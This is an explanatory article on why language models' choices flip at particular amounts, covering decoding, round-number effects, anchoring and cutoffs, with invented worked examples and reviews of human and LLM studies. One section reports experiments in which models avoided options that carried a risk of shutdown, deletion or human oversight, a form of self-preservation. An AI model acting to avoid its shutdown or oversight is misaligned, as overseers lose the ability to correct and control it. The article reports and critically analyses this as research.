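# Why a language model's choice flips at a particular number: anchoring, round numbers and salient thresholds

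## What an abrupt flip is and what can cause it

A large language model is a program that continues text, and people now use such programs to make decisions for them, such as whether to buy something, wait or take an offer. Researchers study these decisions by asking the same question many times while raising one amount in it step by step. The answers often shift gradually as the amount rises, but sometimes they flip at a single figure.

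In an invented example, a model manages a user's appointments and can pay a fee to spare the user a two-hour wait. Only the fee varies between prompts. The model accepts in every run at $90, $95 and $99, and refuses in every run at $100 and above. Its choice curve shows the share of runs in which it accepts at each fee. A flip is a change in the majority choice between two neighbouring amounts. The switch point is the amount at which both answers are equally likely, which here is between $99 and $100.

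One could conclude that the model values two hours of the user's time at just under $100, and researchers do read switch points this way. In *Cash or Comfort?*, Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues (2025) defined the price of an inconvenience as the payment at which a model accepts it half the time. In *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?*, Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024) looked for the level of threatened pain at which models gave up points in a game. They did this to inform the debate on whether such models could be sentient, but warned that the game is not a decisive test.

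If the invented model refused $100 because 100 is a round number, we learn little from the figure about how it values the two hours. It might also refuse $100 for a five-hour wait. Several of the six real models that Cedro and colleagues tested tended to reject payments of exactly €10, €100 or €1,000. An ordinary preference for money would not make a model less likely to accept €100 than slightly smaller or larger amounts, so something about the figure itself must have played a part in those refusals.

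### How a prompt becomes a choice

A model reads its prompt as a series of tokens, which *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines as words or parts of words. A long numeral may take up several tokens. The network uses the tokens so far to compute a raw score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. The softmax formula turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing the result by the sum of these powers over all tokens. The program then selects one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A number the model has just written therefore influences the next step in the same way as a number in the prompt.

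One way to select the token is greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable one. Another is sampling, which draws a token at random according to the probabilities, usually after dividing every logit by a setting called the temperature. A low temperature can turn a small lead in the logits into near certainty. In a worked example from Jurafsky and Martin, the words "all" and "the" have logits of 1.2 and 0.9 and compete with two weaker candidates. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.1 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.95 and reduces that of "the" from 0.33 to 0.05.

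For a choice between two answers only the difference between their logits matters, the logit margin. With a margin m in favour of accepting and a temperature τ, the probability of accepting is 1 / (1 + e^(−m/τ)). Suppose the invented model's margin falls by 0.2 with each extra dollar and reaches zero at $99.50. Its choices then look like this:

| Fee | Logit margin | Accepts at temperature 1 | Accepts at temperature 0.1 | Accepts under greedy decoding |
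|---|---|---|---|---|
| $90 | 1.9 | 87% | 100% | always |
| $95 | 0.9 | 71% | 100% | always |
| $99 | 0.1 | 52% | 73% | always |
| $100 | −0.1 | 48% | 27% | never |
| $105 | −1.1 | 25% | 0% | never |
| $110 | −2.1 | 11% | 0% | never |

Under greedy decoding, the model's choice flips completely between $99 and $100, although nothing special happens there. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) proves more generally that a pass-or-fail measure jumps where the underlying score crosses the pass mark, even if the score itself doesn't jump. The theorem is about benchmark scores, but greedy decoding works the same way, with a margin of zero as the pass mark.

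So a hundred identical greedy answers are not evidence of a strong preference. Huang and Liu (2026) make this point in *When Every Choice Is Correct* about models that must pick a number from 1 to 30. When they scored all thirty answers in Qwen3-8B, a small open model, the probability was 0.53 for 15 and 0.47 for 17. That difference should be enough for greedy decoding to return 15 every time.

### The candidate causes

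The simplest candidate cause, shown in the table, is a steep but smooth preference. The model's preference changes with the amount, mostly over a short range, and greedy decoding turns that change into an abrupt flip. Some preferences are steep even without greedy decoding. In the shopping experiments of *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025), which covered 17 models, price made choices nearly deterministic when the products had equal ratings.

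Testing only widely spaced amounts can also produce an apparent flip. An experimenter who tries only $10, $100 and $1,000 and sees the first refusal at $100 knows only that the switch point lies between $10 and $100. *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?* (2026) had this limitation when it tested how a model turns vague words such as "drastically" into numerical changes to an allocation. Round starting allocations tended to go with round outputs, but the study used too few starting points to test for a round-number effect or to find exactly where the model's behaviour changed.

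A round-number effect is a change in choice that depends on how round a number is rather than on its size. Models favour round figures when they write numbers. In *One Size Fits None* (2026), a study of investment advice, between 89% and 100% of the percentages that models recommended without web search were multiples of 5, compared with the 20% expected from an even spread. This finding doesn't show whether a round figure in the prompt changes a model's decision.

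A learned cutoff is a threshold that the model has picked up from law, custom or professional practice, such as a legal age of 18. In the appointment case, it might be a common office rule that expenses of $100 or more need a manager's approval. A flip at such a cutoff reflects knowledge about the world and may be sensible.

An anchor is a number shown before a judgment that pulls the judgment towards it. If the prompt mentions that the user's last appointment cost $100, that price may set the switch point. People show this effect, and Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, also found it in simulated price negotiations between models.

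Two other possible causes involve how a model handles numerals internally. Many models split "99" and "100" into different numbers of tokens, so a one-dollar difference also changes the form of the input. A model may also hold numbers in a log-compressed representation, an internal coding in which pairs of numbers with the same ratio are the same distance apart. The step from $1 to $2 is then as long as the step from $100 to $200, and the step from $99 to $100 is tiny. Compression by itself would therefore smooth over a flip at $100, but it changes how steep the choice curve looks at small and large amounts.

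### Where the terms come from: experiments on people

The term "anchoring" comes from psychology. In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) asked people to estimate percentages, such as the share of African countries in the United Nations. They spun a wheel of fortune in front of each group to get a number between 0 and 100. Participants said whether the true value was higher or lower than that number, then moved up or down from it to reach their estimate. The median estimate was 25 in groups that started from 10 and 45 in groups that started from 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

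In their second demonstration, Tversky and Kahneman gave high-school students five seconds to estimate a product, without supplying a separate number as an anchor. One group saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and the other saw the same factors in ascending order. The median estimate was 2,250 for the descending order and 512 for the ascending order, and the correct answer is 40,320. Tversky and Kahneman attributed both results to insufficient adjustment, meaning that people start from a value, which may be the result of their own first few multiplications, and stop adjusting too soon. A model that writes out its reasoning also adds intermediate figures to its own context, so a search for anchors has to include the text that the model generated.

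Research on prices has measured how people respond to the form of a numeral when the amount hardly changes. Left-digit bias is the tendency to judge $2.99 as much lower than $3.00 because the first digit differs. Thomas and Morwitz (2005), in *Penny Wise and Pound Foolish*, tested when this happens. Their summary for general readers, *Ever wonder why soap retails for $1.99 instead of $2.00?*, describes a study in which 52 students rated how high the prices of pens were next to a rival pen at $4.00. A one-cent difference affected the ratings between $2.99 and $3.00 but not between $3.59 and $3.60, where the first digit stays the same. In another study, the gap between $3.99 and $4.00 mattered when the rival price was one dollar away but not when it was two dollars away. Sokolova, Seenivasan and Thomas (2020), in *The left-digit bias*, argue that the bias is stronger when both prices are in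 view than when people have to recall one of them. A prompt that lists two prices resembles having both in view, at least on the surface.

These were ratings and small samples. Sales data show the same thing in actual purchases:

- List, Muir and colleagues (2023), in *Left-Digit Bias at Lyft*, studied over 600 million sessions on a ride-hailing app and then ran a field experiment with 21 million passengers. About half of the downward slope of the demand curve came in jumps at whole-dollar prices, for example between $13.99 and $14.00.
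- Strulov-Shlain (2023), in *More than a Penny's Worth*, used scanner data on 3,500 products at 25 US chains. Shoppers reacted to a one-cent rise from a price ending in 99 as if it were a rise of more than 20 cents.
- Lacetera, Pope and Sydnor, in *Heuristic Thinking and Limited Attention in the Car Market*, looked at more than 22 million wholesale used-car sales. Prices dropped sharply at every 10,000 miles on the odometer and less sharply at every 1,000.

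Although round prices can put buyers off, Snir, Chen and Levy (2022), in *Zero-Ending Prices, Cognitive Convenience, and Price Rigidity*, found that prices ending in 0 raised demand in two sets of US retail data. They attribute this to round prices taking less effort to process. Convenience of payment cannot fully explain the use of such prices, because they were also common in Israeli convenience stores when the law rounded cash payments to the nearest ten agorot, so a round price saved nobody any coins. Roundness could therefore make a language model either more or less willing to accept $100.

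Economists and psychologists also disagree about why endings matter. Some think people misperceive the amount because they read from left to right or round down, while others think a final 9 has come to signal a discount. Snir and colleagues describe an experiment by Levy and others in which people had to pick the larger or smaller of two figures quickly. Endings in 9 led to more mistakes when the figures were prices but had no effect when they were plain numbers, which favours the signal explanation. This result fits poorly with Thomas and Morwitz's finding of traces of the left-digit effect in response times to plain numbers.

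*Left-Digit Bias* (Patel, 2026) proposes a third account, which bears most directly on the invented model. A shopper first checks whether a price is below a personal whole-dollar limit and only then weighs the product against its price. Someone who values a cleaning product at $3.40 but has a limit of $3 buys it at $2.99 and refuses it at $3.00. The observed cutoff is the lower of the two figures, so it may be less than the product is worth to the buyer. Patel applied this account to an earlier tax experiment in which US consumers stated the most they would pay for household goods, and treated every whole-dollar answer as such a limit. On that assumption, about half of the people who gave whole-dollar answers valued the product at over 10% more than the price they stated. A flip at $100 could similarly understate a model's valuation.

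### Several causes at once

Most of these causes can operate together, and a small one can decide the exact figure when a larger one has brought the model close to indifference. Suppose again that the invented model's margin falls by 0.2 per dollar, but that it reaches zero at $103 and any three-digit fee lowers it by a further 0.8. At $99 the margin is 0.8, so the model leans towards accepting. At $100 it is 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, so the model leans towards refusing. The flip has moved from $103 to $100. The same reduction at a fee far below the switch point would not change the choice. The model in this example does have a preference about the cost, but $100 is not its valuation.

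The causes come apart when an experimenter changes the prompt, since each implies a different pattern:

| Candidate cause | Change to make | Pattern to expect if the cause is at work |
|---|---|---|
| Steep but smooth preference | Sample at temperature 1 at closely spaced fees; then lengthen the wait | Acceptance falls over a range of fees, and the switch point rises with the length of the wait |
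| Coarse set of amounts | Add fees between those already tried | The flip settles at a figure that the first test skipped |
| Round-number effect | State the same sum as a less round numeral, for instance in another currency | The flip disappears or moves to a round numeral in the new currency |
| Learned cutoff | Restate the sum; then move to a setting where the rule does not apply | The flip stays at the same quantity, then disappears in the new setting |
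| Anchor | Change or remove the other number in the prompt | The switch point moves with that number |
| Splitting into tokens | Write the same amount so that it splits differently | The flip changes with the split |
| Log-compressed representation | Raise the stakes and the fees tenfold | The fall in acceptance spreads over about ten times as many dollars, with no jump at a particular numeral |

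Between $99 and $100, the first digit, the number of digits, the roundness and often the number of tokens all change together, so a flip there is hard to attribute to any one of them. In *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, Cacioli (2026) found that six open models represented numbers on opposite sides of 10 or 100 further apart than log compression alone would predict. The extra gap at 10 appeared even in Llama 3, which reads "9" and "10" each as one token, so a change in token count cannot be necessary for it. A wider gap between representations does not by itself show that a model's decision changes. Other pairs of fees help narrow down the cause of a flip. Between $199 and $200, the first digit and the roundness change while the number of digits stays the same, and between $109 and $110, only a weaker difference in roundness remains.

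## Measuring the choice at many amounts

Each possible cause of a flip would produce a pattern across many amounts, so the first step is to measure the choice curve accurately enough to see such a pattern.

### Drawing the curve

If an experimenter tries only $1, $10, $100 and $1,000, the first refusal has to come at a round number. A first refusal at $100 is not evidence of a round-number effect, because a model that switches at $14, $37 or $99.50 would give the same answers.

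A coarse first pass still finds the right region with few queries. The experimenter can then keep halving the interval, and seven halvings narrow the gap between $10 and $100 to less than a dollar. Halving assumes that the curve crosses 50% only once, but some real curves cross it more than once. A full scan at the end is therefore safer, for instance every dollar from $85 to $115. The experimenter should keep the rest of the prompt fixed, including any other amounts. In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) studied the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or rejects. Models differed from one another, but their behaviour was predictable given the size of the sum and the type of opponent.

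Each amount needs repeated runs in separate conversations. With 50 runs, an observed share of 50% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. At temperature 1, the invented model accepts 52% of the time at $99 and 48% at $100. Detecting that difference reliably would take roughly 1,600 runs at each fee.

If the model's token probabilities are available, the experimenter can read them once instead of doing all those runs. The experimenter adds up the probabilities of every token that means "accept", such as the letter A with and without a space before it, and does the same for "refuse". At temperature 1, the logarithm of the ratio of the two sums is the logit margin. This only works when the model gives its answer first. If it writes out its reasoning before answering, the final probabilities depend on what it happened to write, so the experimenter has to sample complete responses.

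The order of the options also matters, because models often favour an option for its position or label. Suppose the invented model's margin for accepting rises by 0.4 when accepting is option A and falls by 0.4 when it is option B. Because the margin changes by 0.2 per dollar, the switch point is $101.50 in one order and $97.50 in the other. Averaging the two margins cancels the bias and puts the switch point at $99.50.

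Responses that pick neither option need their own column in the data. A model may decline to answer, ask for more information or write something unusable. If the experimenter counts these responses as refusals of the fee, the curve can fall for reasons unrelated to the size of the fee.

### Switch point, width and temperature

Researchers usually summarise a choice curve with a logistic model:

P(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(b0 + b1·x)))

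P(x) is the share of runs in which the model accepts the amount x, and b0 + b1·x is the log odds of acceptance. The log odds are zero where P is one half, so the switch point is −b0/b1. They are 2.197 where P is 90% and −2.197 where it is 10%, so the width of the range between those two points is 4.39/|b1|. For the invented model, b0 is 19.9 and b1 is −0.2, which gives a switch point of $99.50 and a width of about $22, from roughly $88.50 to $110.50.

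The slope and the switch point measure different things. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) fits similar curves to risk decisions. It treats a steep curve as a sign of sensitivity to the circumstances and a shifted curve as a sign of a constant tendency towards caution or boldness.

Temperature divides both b0 and b1, so it changes the width but not the switch point. At temperature 0.1, the invented model's curve falls from 90% to 10% within $2.20. Greedy decoding is the limit as temperature approaches zero, where the width is zero whatever the original slope. Economists call the same formula quantal response and use it to model people who usually, but not always, choose the better option. In *Decision Aggregation under Quantal Response*, Huang, Xia and Kong (2026) give the example of an investor for whom buying a stock has an expected payoff of −0.2. At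 the noise level in their example, the investor buys 27% of the time, and without noise never buys. They also report that logistic curves closely fit the choices of language models.

A plot of the log odds against the amount shows the slope that greedy decoding hides. A smooth preference gives a smooth line at any temperature. The line breaks only if the margin itself jumps, as in one version of the example, where any three-digit fee lowered the invented model's margin by an extra 0.8.

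### Points against pain

Keeling and colleagues based their design on animal research. In an experiment they cite, hermit crabs abandoned a poor shell after an average shock of 15 volts and a good shell only after 17.7 volts, so the switch point depended on the shell's value to the crab.

In the version for language models, Keeling and colleagues asked the model to answer 1, 2 or 3. They told it that it would receive that many points and that its goal was to score as high as possible, but that choosing 3 would also bring a momentary feeling of pain. One set of prompts rated the pain from 1 to 10, where 10 was the worst imaginable, and another used eight descriptions from "extremely mild" to "excruciating". A second experiment replaced the pain with a feeling of pleasure for choosing 2. They ran each prompt 50 times on nine models at temperature 1. In a control prompt without pain or pleasure,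 every model chose 3 in all 50 runs.

Keeling and colleagues then fitted a logistic curve to the share of runs in which a model chose 3. The table gives the statistically significant slopes. An asterisk marks the cases they count as trade-offs, in which the majority switched away from 3 as the intensity rose. The widths are calculated from the slopes on the numeric pain scale.

| Model | Pain, 1 to 10 | Width in steps | Pain, in words | Pleasure, 1 to 10 | Pleasure, in words |
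|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −2.79* | 1.6 | no finite slope* | – | – |
| GPT-4o | −1.61* | 2.7 | −0.76 | −1.04* | −0.89* |
| Command R+ | −1.46* | 3.0 | −0.55* | −0.32* | −0.98* |
| GPT-4o mini | −1.18 | 3.7 | – | −1.00 | −1.08* |
| Llama 3.1 405B | −0.86 | 5.1 | – | −0.38 | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.11 | 40 | – | – | −0.11 |
| Claude 3 Opus | – | – | – | −0.33 | −0.82 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | – | – | – | – | – |
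| PaLM 2 | – | – | – | – | – |

A model can have a statistically significant slope without switching its majority choice anywhere on the scale. On the numeric pain scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o switched between levels 2 and 3, and Command R+ between levels 5 and 6. GPT-4o mini already avoided the pain in most runs at level 1. Llama 3.1 405B still took the points in most runs at level 10, and a fit to its counts gives a switch point of about 10.4, above the scale's maximum. Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 avoided even the mildest pain in every run, so there is no curve to fit.

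These summaries can depend on a few runs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose 3 in all 50 runs at each of levels 1 and 2, in 15 runs at level 3, in none at level 4, in two at level 5 and in one at level 6. The width of 1.6 steps depends on the three answers at levels 5 and 6, out of 500 runs in total. Without them, the best-fitting curve would be infinitely steep.

For GPT-4o, the fitted curve puts the flip too high. A fit to the model's counts reproduces the published slope but gives a switch point of about 3.2. At level 3, the curve gives a 56% share of runs in which the model chooses 3, but the actual share was 40%. Finding the exact number at which a choice flips therefore requires the raw shares as well as the fitted switch point.

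On the numeric pleasure scale, the share of runs in which Command R+ took the points crossed 50% twice. It took them in 21 of 50 runs at level 1, in 38 at level 2 and in 15 at level 5. A logistic curve can cross 50% only once, so a single switch point misdescribes this model's choices.

Refusals to answer need to be treated separately, as the results for Claude 3 Opus show. It chose the pleasurable option once in 900 runs, according to Keeling and colleagues' tables, yet they describe it as showing graded sensitivity to pleasure rewards, and both of its pleasure slopes are significant. The regression put refusing to play and choosing 1, which brings neither pleasure nor many points, in the same category as choosing pleasure. On the worded scale, the slope comes almost entirely from refusals, which occurred in 39 of 50 runs for "intense" pleasure and in all 50 for "extremely intense". On the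 numeric scale, it comes mostly from choosing 1.

### Irregular results on the worded scales

Keeling and colleagues report that Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed perfect separation on the worded pain scale, meaning that the intensity fully determined its answer at every level. But the table shows an exception at "moderate", where the model took the points in 9 of 50 runs. It took them in every run up to "mild" and in none from "intense" upwards. Because only one level has mixed answers, there is still no finite best-fitting slope. The flip lies between "mild" and "moderate", and the scale is too coarse to show how steep it is.

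Command R+ took the points in all 50 runs at "intense" pain, in 5 at "very intense" and in none at "extremely intense", but at "excruciating" it took them in 49. Claude 3 Opus never traded pain against points, but it declined to play in 38 of 50 runs at "extremely intense" and in only 4 at "excruciating".

Keeling and colleagues suggest that these models did not register the intended order of the descriptions. They attribute the blanket avoidance of pain to safety training, and some of Claude 3 Opus's replies mention self-harm. Training to be helpful could explain why several models always chose points over pleasure, since the user had asked for points.

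The wording may also have had its own effect. GPT-4o avoided "extremely mild" pain in 45 of 50 runs but pain of level 1 in only 2. Each is the lowest level on its scale, though the two may not be equally intense. Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) suggest in *Beyond Mimicry* that the word "extremely" can make a mild sensation look severe. A model that reacts to the word rather than the intensity makes the same kind of error as one that reacts to how round a number is.

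Some figures in the text of the 2024 paper do not match its tables, and the tables are the better source. The text lists five models as showing graded avoidance on the worded pain scale but gives the total as four out of nine. In 46 of 50 runs at "excruciating", Claude 3 Opus chose 2 according to the table but 1 according to the text. For the numeric pleasure scale, the text repeats odds ratios from the worded scale. The odds ratio for one step is e^b1, so a slope of −0.33 gives 0.72, as in the table, not 0.44. Several rows for Command R+ add up to 49 runs, not 50.

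A deeper limitation is that Keeling and colleagues varied only the pain or pleasure, never the points. Their switch points show how much stated pain it took to change an answer, but not whether a larger reward would have raised that level. The crab experiment could show that a better shell raised the switch point because it varied both the shock and the shell.

### The game with later models

In *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, Bianco and Shiller (2026) ran the pain game on Gemma 2 9B, a small open model, which avoided the painful option almost completely at every level. Mikaelson and colleagues extended the game, keeping its structure but replacing pain with things that could happen to a model: less computing power, restricted capabilities, human oversight, shutdown or deletion. The reward was free time. They tested eight models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini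 2.5 Pro, with 50 runs at each level from 0 to 10.

Of the 48 combinations of model and outcome, 23 had a significant slope. The switch point was within the scale in 16 of these according to the results table, but 15 according to the text.

The clearest flip came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which took the points when the risk of deletion was 4 out of 10 or less and avoided them when it was 5 or more. The table lists a switch point of 4.50 and a slope of −4.63. Because the answers separate perfectly, 4.50 is only the midpoint between two tested levels, and the slope does not measure steepness. The true threshold could be a 41% risk or a 50% risk. Mikaelson and colleagues interpret the result as a weighing of risk against points, but a fixed rule of avoiding the points whenever the risk is at least 50% would produce the same answers.

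Seventeen of the 23 significant slopes belong to curves that Mikaelson and colleagues classify as unstable. Their criteria for a stable change allow no reversal between neighbouring levels, but with 50 runs, sampling error alone can cause small reversals, so the label probably overstates how irregular the curves are. Some curves were still irregular. When the penalty was human oversight, Claude Sonnet 4.5's share of points-maximising answers was 100% at one level and 0% at another. The fitted slope of −0.43 describes this behaviour poorly because it implies a gradual decline over about ten steps.

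Switch points also moved when the wording changed. Mikaelson and colleagues added a sentence saying that this was the final round of the game and ran each prompt ten times. GPT-4o's switch point for oversight fell from 7.34 to 3.82, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's results hardly changed. A reported switch point should therefore come with its exact prompt. Because a scale from 0 to 10 has few round numbers, neither study can test for a round-number effect at amounts like $100.

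### Whether token probabilities behave like preferences

It is tempting to treat the logit margin as the strength of a preference. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, examined when this is justified. They start from the random utility model in economics, in which a person picks the option with the highest total of a fixed value and a random disturbance:

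U = u + τε

Sampling from a softmax is provably an exact case of this model. The logit is the fixed value u, and the temperature τ scales the disturbance ε, which follows a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve. Economists have to infer a person's values from choices, but they can read an open language model's values directly from its logits.

The proof applies to any program that samples from a softmax, even one with arbitrary logits, so it doesn't show that the logits reflect a stable preference. Buchanan and Foster tested whether they do in twelve models, seven open and five proprietary. The models chose between investments with different expected returns and standard deviations (a measure of risk), replying with a single letter. Scores run from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect.

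| Test | What the model has to do | Scores across the models |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Answer with one of the letters on offer | 0.758 to 1.000 |
| Reflexivity | Give two identical investments equal probability | 0.000 to 0.836, with nine models below 0.1 |
| Monotonicity | Favour an investment with a higher return and lower risk | 1.000 for all |
| Transitivity | Prefer A to C if it prefers A to B and B to C | 0.857 to 1.000 |
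| Continuity | Reach indifference somewhere as one option gradually improves | 1.000 for all |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Keep the odds between two options the same when a clearly worse third one appears | 0.122 to 0.920 |

The perfect continuity scores do not rule out abrupt flips. The test checks only that the margin is on one side of zero at some tested points and on the other side at others, so a model that flips suddenly at a round number would pass. The open models provide better evidence of smoothness, because a simple formula based on return and risk explained between 89% and 98% of the variation in their margins. Most of the variation was therefore gradual, although the rest could still include a small jump at particular figures.

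The low reflexivity scores come from position bias. To correct for it, Buchanan and Foster presented each pair in both orders and took half the difference between the two margins, as in the appointment example. They argue that the bias does no economic harm when the investments are identical, since either answer leads to the same portfolio. But near a switch point, where the options are also close in value, a bias towards one letter can decide the answer.

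The scores are hard to compare between models because they depend on the size of the logits. Llama 3.1 8B has the best reflexivity score, 0.836, which corresponds to a lean of about 0.33 logits towards one letter, but an extra percentage point of expected return changes its margin by only 0.039. If the same lean applied to unequal investments, it would offset more than 8 percentage points of return, in an experiment where returns ranged from 2% to 18%.

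Because independence can fail, the measured curve can depend on which options the prompt offers. A prompt that offers "accept" and "refuse" may produce a different curve from one that also offers "reschedule", even if the model never chooses to reschedule.

### Allowing "equal" or "depends"

A forced choice between two answers produces a switch point even when the model is nearly indifferent over a wide range of amounts. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when models can avoid choosing. The study asked 24 models to rank 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, first through abstract comparisons and then through 3,000 dilemmas in which the values conflicted. In some conditions the models could also answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends".

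Models gave one of these two answers in 48% to 100% of the abstract comparisons. The two rankings became more alike when models could give these answers in the abstract comparisons but still had to choose in the dilemmas. For Llama 3.1 405B, the rank correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7, presumably because only firm preferences remained in the abstract ranking. When models could also abstain in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models, because few definite choices were left to rank.

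Mahajan and colleagues conclude that forced choices often hide uncertainty or indifference, but their experiment only partly supports this. They used deterministic decoding, so a model that leaned slightly towards "Depends" could give that answer every time. Training may also have made models noncommittal about moral questions, so the extra answers might measure caution as well as indifference. Their prompts also didn't vary any amount, so the results are only indirect evidence about choice curves.

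In the appointment example, the model might accept fees up to $92, answer "equal" from $93 to $106 and refuse from $107. The choice then has two switch points, at $93 and $107, with a band of indifference between them. A forced choice leaves only one switch point, and a small influence such as a round number can determine where in the band it falls. "Depends" belongs in a separate column from "equal", because it may mean that the prompt lacks information the decision needs, such as how busy the user is that day.

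Running the question both with and without an "equal" option helps show whether the model has a definite cutoff. If the forced choice flips at $100 but the model answers "equal" at all the surrounding fees when it can, a weak cause is enough to explain why the flip happens at $100. If the model goes straight from accepting $99 to refusing $100 even when "equal" is available, a definite cutoff at $100 becomes more likely.

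## Telling a round-number effect from a learned cutoff

When a model's choice flips at $100, its choices at amounts just above $100 usually show whether a round-number effect or a learned cutoff is responsible. The choice flips back at the next amount if the cause is a round-number effect, and stays flipped if it is a learned cutoff.

### Bumps and steps

A regression can estimate the size of a bump:

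logit P = a + b ln x + c R(x)

Logit P is the log odds that the model accepts the amount x. R(x) is 1 for round amounts and 0 otherwise. The terms a + b ln x describe a smooth preference, in which doubling x always changes the log odds equally, and c is the additional change in the log odds when x is round. To test for a cutoff at an amount k, the experimenter adds a term d·S(x), where S(x) is 0 below k and 1 at or above k.

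Suppose a model decides whether its user should wait in return for a payment. For payments around $30 its logit is about −0.5, so it accepts 38% of the time. If roundness adds 1.2, the logit at $30 becomes 0.7 and the model accepts 67% of the time. A cutoff of the same size gives the same answer at $30 but a different one at $31:

| Payment | Smooth preference only | Bump of 1.2 at $30 | Step of 1.2 from $30 |
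|---|---|---|---|
| $29 | 38% | 38% | 38% |
| $30 | 38% | 67% | 67% |
| $31 | 38% | 38% | 67% |
| $32 | 38% | 38% | 67% |

With the bump, the majority choice flips at only one amount. About 45 runs at each amount give an 80% chance of distinguishing a rate of 38% from a rate of 67%.

The same bump is easy to miss when the model is far from indifferent. At a logit of −3, it raises acceptance only from 5% to 14%. An experimenter should therefore look for bumps in the log odds at every round amount, including those where the majority choice stays the same.

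A bump at the switch point can look like a step. In the appointment example, the margin is 0.1 at a fee of $99 and −0.1 at $100. If roundness lowers the margin by a further 0.8 at $100, the model accepts in 52% of runs at $99, 29% at $100 and 43% at $101. Greedy decoding hides the recovery at $101, because the model refuses every fee of $100 or more with or without the bump.

Testing several round amounts gives better evidence than testing one. A general round-number effect should also appear at $90 and $110, whereas the effect of a rule about $100 should appear only at $100. The experimenter needs to decide in advance what counts as round, such as multiples of 10, because someone who tries enough definitions will find one that fits the results.

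Some steps come from how a number is written, not from a learned rule. If a model reacted to first digits, as people do with prices, its curve would have steps at $90, $100 and $200, but not at $110. If it reacted to three-digit numerals, its curve would have a single lasting step at $100, exactly as a learned cutoff would produce. The shape of the curve can't distinguish these last two causes, so the experimenter also has to change how the prompt states the amount.

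### Round amounts in the prompt

The refusals of round payments that Cedro and colleagues observed look like downward bumps in acceptance. They were clearest for DeepSeek-V3 when the user had to wait for an appointment, and for Llama 3.3 when a food delivery was late. The models went back to accepting payments slightly above €10 and €100, which a cutoff would not explain. We can't tell whether they would do the same above €1,000, because that was the highest payment in the experiment.

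Each combination of payment and inconvenience had only five runs, too few to establish a bump on its own. The evidence for a bump is that the refusals form a line across many different waiting times.

It is less certain that roundness caused them. The prompt always gave the payment in euros and cents, so €100 would have appeared as "100 euros and 0 cents". The payments for the fitted curves rose in 100 logarithmic steps of about 10% each. If the rest of the experiment used similar steps, nearly all the other payments had nonzero cents, such as 109 euros and 65 cents. The models may have reacted to "0 cents", or to any whole number of euros. Adding payments of €97 and €103 would test this, as would writing the sum as "€100".

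In *CBEval*, Shaikh, Dandekar and colleagues (2024) asked models to choose between two stocks, one of which made a loss a given percentage of the time. They tested every whole-number percentage from 0 to 100 and recorded the probability that the model named stock A. For GPT-4o mini, this probability had prominent peaks at multiples of 10, with lower values on both sides. They had expected it to fall steadily as the loss became more frequent.

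The direction of the effect is unclear because the paper contradicts itself about the prompt. According to the text, GPT-4o mini was told about losses on stock A, so a peak would mean that a round percentage made the losing stock more attractive. According to the graph's caption, the prompt was about losses on stock B, so a peak would mean that a round percentage made the losing stock less attractive. There are bumps at round numbers either way, but the sign of c depends on which account is correct.

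Shaikh and colleagues did not estimate how large the bumps were or how often they changed the preferred stock. They found that GPT-4o mini still treated losses up to 20% of the time as acceptable. Because 20 is a multiple of 10, a bump may have helped put the limit there. GPT-4o preferred the other stock at every loss percentage above 0, so its majority choice did not flip at a later round number. The experiment covers one type of prompt and two models from 2024, so it is weak evidence about current models.

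### Round amounts in the answer

Models also produce round numbers of their own. In another experiment by Shaikh and colleagues, a model graded 1,000 student essays from 1 to 100. The grades clustered on multiples of 5, and the most common grade across their datasets was 65. This experiment measured which numbers a model gives, not how it responds to numbers it is offered.

*One Size Fits None* shows that how often a model names round numbers can depend on what it has just read. The study gave four GPT models 1,000 invented client profiles and asked them to divide each client's money among 20 products. When the GPT-5.4 models had to search the web first, the share of their percentages divisible by 5 fell from 89–97% to 63–69%. GPT-4o's share fell only from 100% to 96%. Greater diversification can't fully explain these drops. Portfolios did become more diversified with web search, and spreading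 money over more products could make the percentages smaller and less round, but GPT-4o's portfolios diversified the most and its rounding changed the least.

The study's benchmark is that 20% of percentages would be multiples of 5 if they were evenly spread. This is too low for a portfolio, because the percentages must add up to 100. If all but one of them are multiples of 5, the last one has to be as well. Human advisers may also prefer round percentages, but the study did not include any human advisers.

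When models pick a number at random, the pattern reverses. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, compared base models, which have only learned to continue text, with versions of the same models that developers had tuned to follow instructions. The prompt asked for a random integer between 1 and an upper limit. Instead of sampling answers, Ansari calculated the probability of each integer:

P(n) = Σ (probability of the tokens that spell n) × (probability of stopping after n)

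The sum covers the usual spelling with and without a leading space. Without the stopping term, the probability of "1" would also include the probability of answering "17".

The table shows the median probability of each group of numbers relative to an even spread, where 1 means no preference. It leaves out the two ends of each range, which models avoid for a separate reason.

| Numbers | Type of model | 1 to 20 | 1 to 30 | 1 to 100 |
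|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiples of 10 | Base | 0.99 | 1.12 | 0.92 |
| Multiples of 10 | Tuned | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Other multiples of 5 | Base | 1.31 | 1.33 | 1.10 |
| Other multiples of 5 | Tuned | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.16 |

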